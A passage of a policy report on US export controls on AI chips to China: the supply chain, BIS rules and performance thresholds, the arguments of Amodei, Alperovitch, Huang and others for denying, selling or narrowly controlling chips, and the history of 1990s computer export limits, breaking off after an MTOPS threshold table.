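# Chip export controls against China: whether strict regimes withstand commercial pressure

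## How chip export controls work and what they are meant to achieve

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without government permission. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. American firms lose sales in a very large market as a result, and some have pressed for looser rules. Whether strict controls survive that pressure, how long they last, and whether they achieve their aims in the meantime depend first on how the industry is structured and what the law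 can cover.

### Who makes an AI chip

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. No company makes one from start to finish. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most AI developers want but owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For Nvidia's leading chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die feed it data. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same die, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100 has five memory stacks, and the H200 has six of a newer type. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly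 all high-bandwidth memory.

Foundries and memory makers in turn depend on toolmakers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the lithography machines for the finest circuit patterns. A few American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, sell most of the machines for the other manufacturing steps. The leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.

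Few firms compete in advanced chip design, largely because of software. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared each vendor's best chips year by year. They found that AMD had pulled 12% ahead of Nvidia in 16-bit arithmetic by 2025 without seriously threatening Nvidia's position. They attribute much of Nvidia's continued lead to CUDA, the programming software on which its customers have built their own. In manufacturing, the barriers are money and experience. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and the share of its chips that work depends on years of running similar production lines. ASML spent decades developing its most advanced chipmaking machines and buys critical parts from specialists that have no equal.

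All these companies are in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security. The controls are feasible because the US government has to persuade or compel only a handful of firms. This concentration also means that a few firms bear most of the cost, and they know exactly how much they are losing.

### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. The Act allows BIS to change its rules without the advance notice and public comment period that American agencies must normally provide. BIS used that freedom in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day of publication. The executive can therefore tighten or loosen a control overnight.

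The basic instrument is the export licence, the government's permission for a controlled export. A company applies, BIS and other departments review the application, and BIS grants or refuses it. Each control comes with a policy on how reviewers should judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The policy also affects how many firms apply, because those that expect a refusal tend not to. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it forecast about 100 more applications a year for this reason.

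A performance threshold is the level of computing performance above which a chip needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The first Trump administration relied mainly on this list and used it against the telecoms firm Huawei and the foundry SMIC. The list's weakness is that it covers only the organisations it names. In November 2020, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly moved research teams with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. For advanced chips, BIS now also considers ownership. On 31 May 2026, it confirmed that sales to any company whose ultimate parent is in China need a licence, wherever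 that company is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule is the most far-reaching of the instruments. Through it, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. If a Chinese firm designs a chip and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan for delivery to Shenzhen, BIS can require a licence because American machines helped to produce it, even though the chip never enters the United States. BIS first used the rule this way against Huawei in 2020. It extended the rule to advanced computing in October 2022 and to chipmaking tools in December 2024, when it also introduced controls that reached South Korean memory makers. The rule is weaker where production depends less on American equipment. In those cases Washington needs other governments to pass their own controls, as the Netherlands and Japan have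 done for chipmaking tools.

These controls applied to goods, software and technical knowledge, but until November 2026 BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this position back to 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The thresholds in numbers

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

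TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts the two on a common scale. If the formats still give different results, the highest result counts.

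A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. It stops a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay below the TPP limit.

Nvidia lists the die area of the H100 and H200 as 814 square millimetres. The H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market, uses the same die with much of it disabled. The calculations below use the 8-bit speeds that IFP lists.

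| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.45 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.45 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.91 |

Since October 2023 a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if it meets any one of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
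- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP allowed by the first limit. The H20 narrowly avoids all four. Its density is well above 1.6, so it avoids the third condition only because its TPP is 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400. An increase from 296 trillion to 300 trillion operations per second would have brought it under the controls. Its TPP is also well above 1,600, so it avoids the fourth condition only because its density is 9% below 3.2. When the design emerged, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

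Nvidia had done much the same a year earlier. The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the computing power for AI work largely intact. BIS then replaced the connection speed test with a density test.

The TPP formula also has no term for memory. Tom's Hardware put the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, and the upper figure is the ratio of their TPPs. Yet SemiAnalysis reported that one of the three chips Nvidia had designed around the 2023 thresholds would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running a finished language model. Both can be true because training a model is usually limited by arithmetic, whereas generating text is usually limited by how quickly the chip can fetch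 data from memory. A threshold on arithmetic alone therefore restricts training much more than running finished models.

In January 2026 BIS did add a memory measure, but as part of a relaxation. Chips bound for China now get case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It still needs a licence because the 2023 thresholds still determine which chips are controlled, and the new limits only determine which of those chips qualify for the more lenient review.

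BIS seems to have drawn the new limits around products already on sale. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and a 25% tariff on certain chip imports followed within days. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the tariff covers two narrow bands of performance, one around the H200 and the other from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, presumably for the AMD chip.

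Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated how much the change narrowed the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, then the B300, and the best one Nvidia could export. The B300's TPP had been 23.6 times that of the best exportable chip, and the change reduced this to 3.54 times. Even the smaller figure somewhat overstates the B300's advantage, because its TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which AI developers had barely begun to use for training. At 8 bits the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

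### The controls from 2018 to November 2026

- August 2018: the Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
- May 2019 and May 2020: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List, then extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for it.
- October 2022: BIS imposes the first China-wide controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the thresholds around TPP and performance density.
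- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more tools and 140 entities.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS licenses sales of the H20 to China.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to remote access and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

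The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, mainly to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licence. Most other countries could buy through approved data centres and within a cap on total computing power. Licence applications for the remaining countries, including China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

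Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. Industry and partner governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026. On the same day, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, a narrower response to part of the old concern about third countries.

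A strict regime, which some writers call maximalist, denies a whole class of technology to a whole country and tries to block shipments through third countries. The Entity List alone is not a strict regime, because unlisted Chinese firms can still buy the technology. The controls of October 2022 and October 2023 came close, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have completed them. Since January 2026, the regime has no longer been strict for the H200 and weaker chips. It remains strict for chips above the new ceilings, and the remote-access rule has made it stricter.

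### Four aims

Officials have given several reasons for the controls, and these do not all call for the same policy. One is to keep China's military from using the chips. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China seeks to turn commercial technology to military ends, and the Congressional Research Service lists thwarting this among the purposes of the controls. Another is to slow China's progress in AI generally, including civilian work. A third is to preserve an American lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cited this lead when he welcomed the remote-access rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The fourth is to gain bargaining leverage. In July 2025 BIS lifted new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Former officials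 objected that the United States had always refused to trade security controls for commercial concessions.

Slowing China's progress and preserving the American lead are different goals. The United States can stay ahead even if China speeds up, provided that it speeds up more itself. The January 2026 rule follows this logic. For any given product, exporters may send China no more than half as much computing power as they have shipped to American customers, and they must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

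IFP, which was critical of selling the H200, forecast that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 sales, it expected the United States to gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The United States stays ahead even at the bottom of that range, so the policy would still meet a narrow version of the third aim, but it would have failed to slow China.

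Limiting the number of chips China can buy does less to serve the military aim. A ban that keeps out nine chips in ten may cripple a company that wants to train a frontier model but barely affect an army that needs a few thousand chips for simulation or targeting. BIS still bars military users under the relaxed rule, but it has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China. Using controls as leverage conflicts with using them to deny access to chips. A control is useful in negotiations only if the other side believes it might be lifted, and lifting it in exchange for a concession restores access to whatever it was blocking.

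### What it means for a regime to hold

Whether an export control regime lasts is a separate question from whether it works. The written rules, the licensing practice and the actual flow of goods often diverge, so in this report a regime lasts only if all three stay restrictive.

The written rule is the easiest part of an export control regime to check and the least informative. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution and kept the ban until the middle of the nineteenth century, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it wholly failed to stop the machines and know-how from reaching the United States and continental Europe. More recently, most of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

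Licensing can weaken an export control even when the rule itself stays the same. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since December 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS licensed over $100 billion of exports to the two companies between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual shipments were probably smaller, because licence holders need not export the full amount, but licensing on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Entity List is a blacklist.

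The flow of goods ultimately matters most to the buyer, but it is the hardest to observe because smugglers do not report their shipments and rented chips never cross a border. Analysts often express this flow in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing performance. On the TPP figures above, an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100.

Chip flows can also stay low for reasons unrelated to the exporting country. In January 2026, just as Washington moved to allow H200 sales to China, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing the chip, and officials told domestic companies not to buy it unless they had to. Low imports in such a month would be evidence of Beijing's policy rather than proof that the American controls had held.

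## Three positions: deny, sell, or control narrowly

Nearly everyone in the American debate over chip controls wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says so as firmly as the people who want to stop him selling to China. They disagree about how selling chips to Chinese companies affects that lead. One camp thinks sales shrink it, because computing power is what China lacks, and so wants to deny China both advanced chips and the machines that make them. Another thinks refusing to sell does more harm, because China will then build its own industry and compete with American firms everywhere else. A third camp, citing the record of earlier export controls, argues that governments can keep only certain goods from a determined buyer for long and should control only those.

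### The case for denial

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the reasoning step by step in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost, which raised the question of whether chips still mattered so much.

He starts from the scaling laws, the observation that models get steadily better as developers put more computation into training them. He illustrates this with round numbers in which each equal gain in ability takes ten times the spending. If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%.

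Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, and Amodei guessed that these cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. He argues that this does not reduce demand for chips, because better models are worth so much that labs spend whatever they save on training a better one. All labs improve faster, and those with more chips stay ahead. He considers DeepSeek's model ordinary progress. By his estimate, a year of efficiency gains would make a model about four times cheaper than its American predecessors, and DeepSeek's was also weaker than those by roughly a factor of two, so a cost of one-eighth of theirs would have been on trend.

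Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips, while China's access would depend on the controls because its own chips could not compete soon. If China got millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might turn more of its talent and capital to military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a while, and that lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

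Much of the argument depends on that last step, because it means the controls have to work only through a short critical period. Without it, a delay of a few years would only mean that China gets to the same place later. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still held that chips and chipmaking tools were the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He thought China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would very likely fall within those years.

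Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, made the same case to the House committee on China in April (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). He argues that computing power must be what holds China back, because both countries have talented researchers and plenty of money. He quotes DeepSeek's founder, who said that the company's problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips. Like Amodei, he expects AI systems to reach a point where they meaningfully speed up their own improvement, and he thinks rivals may never catch up with whoever gets there first.

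Alperovitch opposes all licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and compares such sales to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race. Chinese law can compel any company in the country to cooperate with the military and intelligence services, so in his view American officials cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones. Case-by-case licensing, the policy for the H200 since January 2026, depends on that distinction. He would also stop sales of the older lithography machines that Huawei's suppliers use to make chips, since a ban on finished chips achieves little if China can buy the equipment to make its own.

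Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that a lead of a year or two would be very valuable. It compares a future in which tighter controls have left American models 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. In April 2026 the company released it only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software first. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American systems. The paper adds that a close race pressures companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

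One objection to denying China advanced chips is that controls drive it to make its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes for chips years before the controls. David Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. These points answer the claim that the controls created China's drive for self-reliance. They are weaker against the claim that the controls sped it up, because an existing programme can still gain a great deal when its domestic customers lose their foreign supplier. Feith responds that China is failing to catch up at the frontier because the controls deny it tools, know-how and time.

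Another objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Anthropic points out that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing power, because researchers have to run experiments, so the side with more chips should also find more of them.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones, which is awkward for this camp. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a widening gap would count as success and a narrow one as evidence of loopholes. Feith similarly treats smuggling as a sign that the policy is "biting". Smuggling does show that Chinese buyers want the chips and cannot freely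 buy them, but not that the controls keep enough of them out. In 2025 Amodei had argued that smugglers might hide a billion dollars of trade but were unlikely to hide ten or a hundred billion, and that the controls were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. By June 2026 Feith was citing an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled through 2025.

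These speakers have a stake in the policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs for customers and needs scarce chips, so it gains if China gets fewer. But its position also risks offending Nvidia, its supplier. When Amodei attacked the H200 decision at Davos in January, Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted that Nvidia was a major investor in his company. Alperovitch has designed a method for locating chips after sale, and he supports a bill that would call for that kind of technology. Feith, now at the Hudson Institute, used to run technology policy at the National Security Council and is partly judging work he and his colleagues did.

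### The case for selling

Huang gave his fullest account in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who put the case for denial to him. Huang's first premise is that China will have plenty of computing power whatever Washington does, because it has abundant electricity, empty data centres and a large chip industry. American data centres need the most efficient chips because power is scarce, he argued, but an operator with nearly free power can use a larger number of older ones. Huang said that the chips China can already make are roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, and that developers trained most current models on Hopper. In his view, China has already passed any threshold of computing power at which it might become dangerous.

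On this premise, refusing to sell chips to China affects whose chips its developers use much more than how many they have. Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that the country contributes more open models (models anyone can download and run) than any other. Most of these models now run best on Nvidia hardware. If Chinese developers moved to Huawei, they would tune their models for its chips, and customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia who wanted those models would have a reason to buy the chips too. Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

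Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, chips above it and applications at the top, and wants the United States to win in every layer. He accuses the other camp of sacrificing the chip layer to protect companies that make models. As a warning, he says similar policies pushed the American telecoms equipment industry out of most of the world, but he does not explain which policies he means.

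Patel thought two of these claims contradicted each other. If Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better, selling them must give China something it would not otherwise have. Huang answered that buyers take what is on offer when they have no better choice. Both claims can be true, but if they are, sales would add to China's computing power. How much they would add depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how much worse they are, and the two men disagreed about those facts. Patel argued that any additional computing power helps China train better models and run more copies of them, which matters if the models can carry out cyberattacks. Huang replied that any additional sale helps American industry. He said several times that the United States should be ahead, but he never directly accepted that selling chips had a security downside.

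Even so, he does not want to sell everything. He told Patel that America should have the best chips, the most chips and the first chance to buy them. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, repeated two of these points to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and said that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. The statement was guarded. Senators wanted to question him about smuggled chips, and he had resigned and returned as chief executive only the month before, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He said that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies, and he did not ask for permission to sell to China. He also admitted that until recently he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

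David Sacks made the argument inside government, as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, Lowe (July 2025) reported that Sacks opposed selling China the latest products but called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted American firms to take market share from Huawei. Feith objects that the H20's memory bandwidth still makes it useful for running models on a large scale.

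Advocates of selling tend to measure success by market share. In an interview posted on Dailymotion, one critic of the Biden administration's limits on sales to the Gulf states said that America will have won if its technology has, say, 80% of the world market in five years. In his view, each country that the US refuses to supply will buy from China. Feith accepts market share as a goal but objects to counting only chips, and only in China. A Chinese cloud company with good American chips can train better models and sell its services in third countries, where it competes with American cloud and model companies. A sale that raises Nvidia's share could therefore reduce the American share of everything built on the chips.

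Another argument for selling is that sales to China pay for research on the next generation of chips, so giving them up would slow American progress as well. Opponents of this argument have stated it more plainly than its supporters. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that lobbies Congress for tighter controls, answers that chipmakers in 2026 could sell everything they could produce, so supply, not demand, limited their income. A chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer at a similar price. Huang's remarks fit this reasonably well. In October 2025 he called it a mistake for the United States to stay out of the Chinese market, but Fortune (2025) also quoted him as saying that Nvidia's forecasts assumed no sales there and that any would be "a bonus". The revenue argument would be stronger in a slump, or for a company with unsold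 stock.

This side has a clear commercial interest, since Huang wants to sell his company's products in what he calls the world's second-largest computing market. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia also has a financial interest on the other side. Patel cited reports that it had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, so it profits if American labs stay ahead. Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China (Video)* (2025) noted that Sacks was a partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures while he held his White House post. By June 2026 Fortune was calling him the former AI czar.

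### How lock-in through CUDA is supposed to work

The claim that sales would keep China dependent rests largely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. A GPU runs ordinary programs poorly, so each kind of calculation needs a kernel, a small program that divides the work among thousands of processing units and keeps them supplied with data. A good kernel is tuned to one chip design. Most developers never write one. They use a general AI framework, which calls libraries of kernels that Nvidia and others have built over about twenty years. To switch to another company's chip, developers need equivalents of all the kernels their software uses, and they have to debug and tune the software again.

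Huang told Patel that the reliability of this software is part of its value. When a program fails on a mature system, the fault is probably in the developer's own code, but on a new system the developer also has to search the large body of code beneath it.

The number of chips already in use adds to the effect. Huang counts several hundred million Nvidia GPUs worldwide, and every large cloud company offers them, so software written for CUDA can run in more places than software written for a rival platform. That attracts new developers, who write more software for CUDA and so give the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia. Huang compares the result with x86 and ARM, the processor designs that have dominated personal computers and phones for decades because so much software already runs on them.

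Expertise has a similar effect. Nvidia assigns engineers to AI labs, and Huang said they often double the speed of a lab's software on chips the lab already owns. Little of that work carries over to a competitor's chip.

According to this theory, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips write for CUDA, their open models run best on Nvidia hardware, and people abroad who use the models buy that hardware too. Huawei has fewer customers, so it earns less and finds fewer bugs, and its software stays worse. A ban reverses this process, because Chinese developers then have to use Huawei's chips and do the tedious work of building libraries that nobody would have built while a better product was on sale. Once they have finished, they have little reason to return to Nvidia. Huang thinks this has partly happened already, though he told Patel it was not too late.

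Huang argues that each chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei does not sell, which deprives a competitor of scale. His argument does not rely on Washington using China's dependence as leverage. Washington could threaten to cut off the supply, but a government that expects such a threat will prepare for it, and carrying it out ends the dependence.

Patel's doubts concern the largest customers. Five big cloud companies account for about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and the labs that rent from them have the resources to write their own kernels. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Patel added that AI systems are particularly well suited to writing kernels, because a computer can check at once whether a new kernel is correct and fast, so switching may quickly become easier. He also mentioned Tesla's cars and Apple's phones, which sold well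 in China without preventing strong Chinese competitors from emerging. Huang answered that programmers cannot switch brands as easily as drivers can, that Anthropic was a unique case, and that models do not run better when moved from Nvidia to other hardware.

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded when President Trump approved H200 sales, predicted that Chinese firms would leave Nvidia within days or weeks once Huawei's chips were good enough. He offered no more evidence for this prediction than Huang did for the opposite one.

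Both sides may be right about different users. A leading lab with hundreds of engineers can probably support several kinds of chip, whereas a hospital or start-up that downloads a free model will use whatever runs without trouble. Lock-in would then be weakest among the Chinese labs that worry advocates of denial, and strongest among the third-country customers Huang hopes to keep. Lock-in also depends on developers being free to choose their chips. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing would rather force Chinese labs to use Huawei, and such an order could override a preference for CUDA.

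### The case for controlling narrowly

The third position takes its central idea, controllability, from a 1995 Stanford University study that helped the Clinton administration justify relaxing American export controls on high-performance computers. Earlier policy had mostly depended on whether a computer was useful to a foreign military. The study added the question of whether a government could keep the computer out of foreign hands. This is hard if the computer is small and cheap, if manufacturers have sold thousands of them through dealers, and if the owner can run, maintain and expand it without the manufacturer's help. On this reasoning, a threshold set below the most powerful uncontrollable computer burdens exporters with paperwork and lost sales without improving the country's security.

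Lithography machines pass this test better than anything else in the AI supply chain. Craig Singleton, a former American diplomat, and Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, argued this in FDD Action's briefing. To produce AI chips in quantity, China needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the two. They saw little that Congress could do directly about memory and packaging, where Chinese firms are making progress, but logic dies depend on ASML's lithography machines. Even the older kind costs about $100 million, fills dozens of freight containers and needs constant attention from ASML's engineers. Because the machines need this servicing, a government can still control them after delivery. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would ban the servicing of such machines in China, and the briefing estimated that this could make Huawei's existing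 fleet obsolete within a few years.

AI chips are harder to control. Few companies design them, which makes control easier, but Nvidia shipped about five million Blackwell chips in 2025, by the briefing's estimate. Each chip is small enough to carry, intermediaries resell servers full of them, and customers abroad can rent their computing power without owning any.

The number of willing suppliers matters as much as the nature of the goods. If the target can buy an equivalent from a company outside the controlling country (known as foreign availability), a ban mostly moves the sale to another seller. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 analysis from a centre-right think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, treats smuggling as the central challenge for the controls and lists foreign availability as another. It notes that American controls have been stricter than those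 of Europe and Asia, so foreign companies could fill the gap that American ones left. It also argues that CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not block it completely. Policymakers should therefore expect controls to slow China rather than stop it.

Alperovitch's figures on chipmaking tools show the scale of the problem, although he uses them to argue for stricter rules. China imported $10.7 billion of this equipment in 2016 and $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. Imports from the United States therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, while imports from everywhere else rose from about $8.2 billion to $46.5 billion. The figures probably exaggerate what American companies lost, because some also supply China from factories abroad,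 as Feith notes.

If the argument is right, a government should concentrate on the few items that meet the test and persuade every country that supplies them to apply the same rule. It should also be reluctant to add unilateral rules on other goods, because each one takes inspectors' time and uses up allies' goodwill, which the more important controls depend on. American Action Forum, however, does not propose lifting controls on chips. It wants better tracking of them and closer coordination with allies.

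A narrow policy could be very strict about a few things. It might ban lithography machines and their servicing outright but still allow many finished chips to be sold. The relaxation of January 2026 instead sorted chips by performance, as Sacks did when he called the H20 deprecated. A controllability test, based on how easily a product escapes control, could lead officials to restrict an old machine while they release a newer chip.

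Advocates of denial accept much of this. Feith says controls have worked best at real chokepoints, and his clearest example is the most advanced lithography machines. Singleton says controls must be multilateral enough to hurt China and not only American firms. They disagree with the narrow view about finished chips, and their argument is reasonable. The Stanford study dealt with individual computers, and a weapons laboratory might need only one, but a company training a frontier model needs many thousands of working chips, so a control that lets some through may still hold it back. Singleton does not expect controls to be perfect and would judge them by the friction they cause Beijing and the time they gain for Washington. By that standard, a product can be worth controlling even if smugglers regularly obtain it.

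### Six questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept from a stronger China. Most of it is about six questions for which the chip controls and earlier export controls provide evidence.

1. **Do governments resist their own firms?** Denial works only if officials go on refusing licences while companies lose a large market and complain about it. Fedasiuk and Singleton want Congress to write the controls into law because they doubt that the executive will hold firm by itself. If they are right to doubt it, a narrower set of rules with fewer losers might last longer.

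2. **Do allied governments hold the line?** Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply much of what China wants. The narrow position depends on their governments' consent. Alperovitch would seek it too, but if persuasion failed he would use the foreign direct product rule to compel their companies.

3. **Does retaliation break the controls?** China can withhold goods that American industry needs, rare earths above all. Feith reports that the Trump administration shelved a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. If such threats usually succeed, the strictness of the written rule matters less than what China can cut off.

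4. **How much leaks?** Amodei's argument can survive the loss of tens of thousands of chips but not of millions. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as much as those that smugglers carry in, since either kind can train a model.

5. **Do the controls slow China?** The case for denial requires a delay long enough to cover the critical period. Huang thinks that China already has the computing power it needs, and that its researchers make up for weaker chips with better algorithms. The narrow position predicts some delay, longest where China depends on a single foreign supplier.

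6. **Do the costs outweigh the gains?** The costs include lost sales, any research that those sales would have paid for, and a stronger Huawei. How large they are depends partly on whether Chinese customers would have stayed with Nvidia anyway, and so on whether lock-in works as Huang describes. The gain is whatever time the controls buy, and the two sides value a year of it very differently.

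## Computers and encryption in the 1990s: two controls that gave way

Long before it controlled AI chips, the United States restricted exports of computers by their performance. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, to coordinate sales to third countries, adding to the limits that Western allies already applied to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that the system worked until the mid to late 1980s because supercomputers were few and large and needed the manufacturer's support for years. A separate control on encryption software had lost most of its force by 2000, and the computer control had by 2002. Companies had campaigned against both, arguing among other things that the technology could no longer be controlled.

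### A threshold that doubled every year

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like today's TPP, this measure ignored memory and the connections between processors. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the licensing threshold rose for China and Russia. From 1996 both countries belonged to "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel, where Washington saw a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion.

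| Date announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

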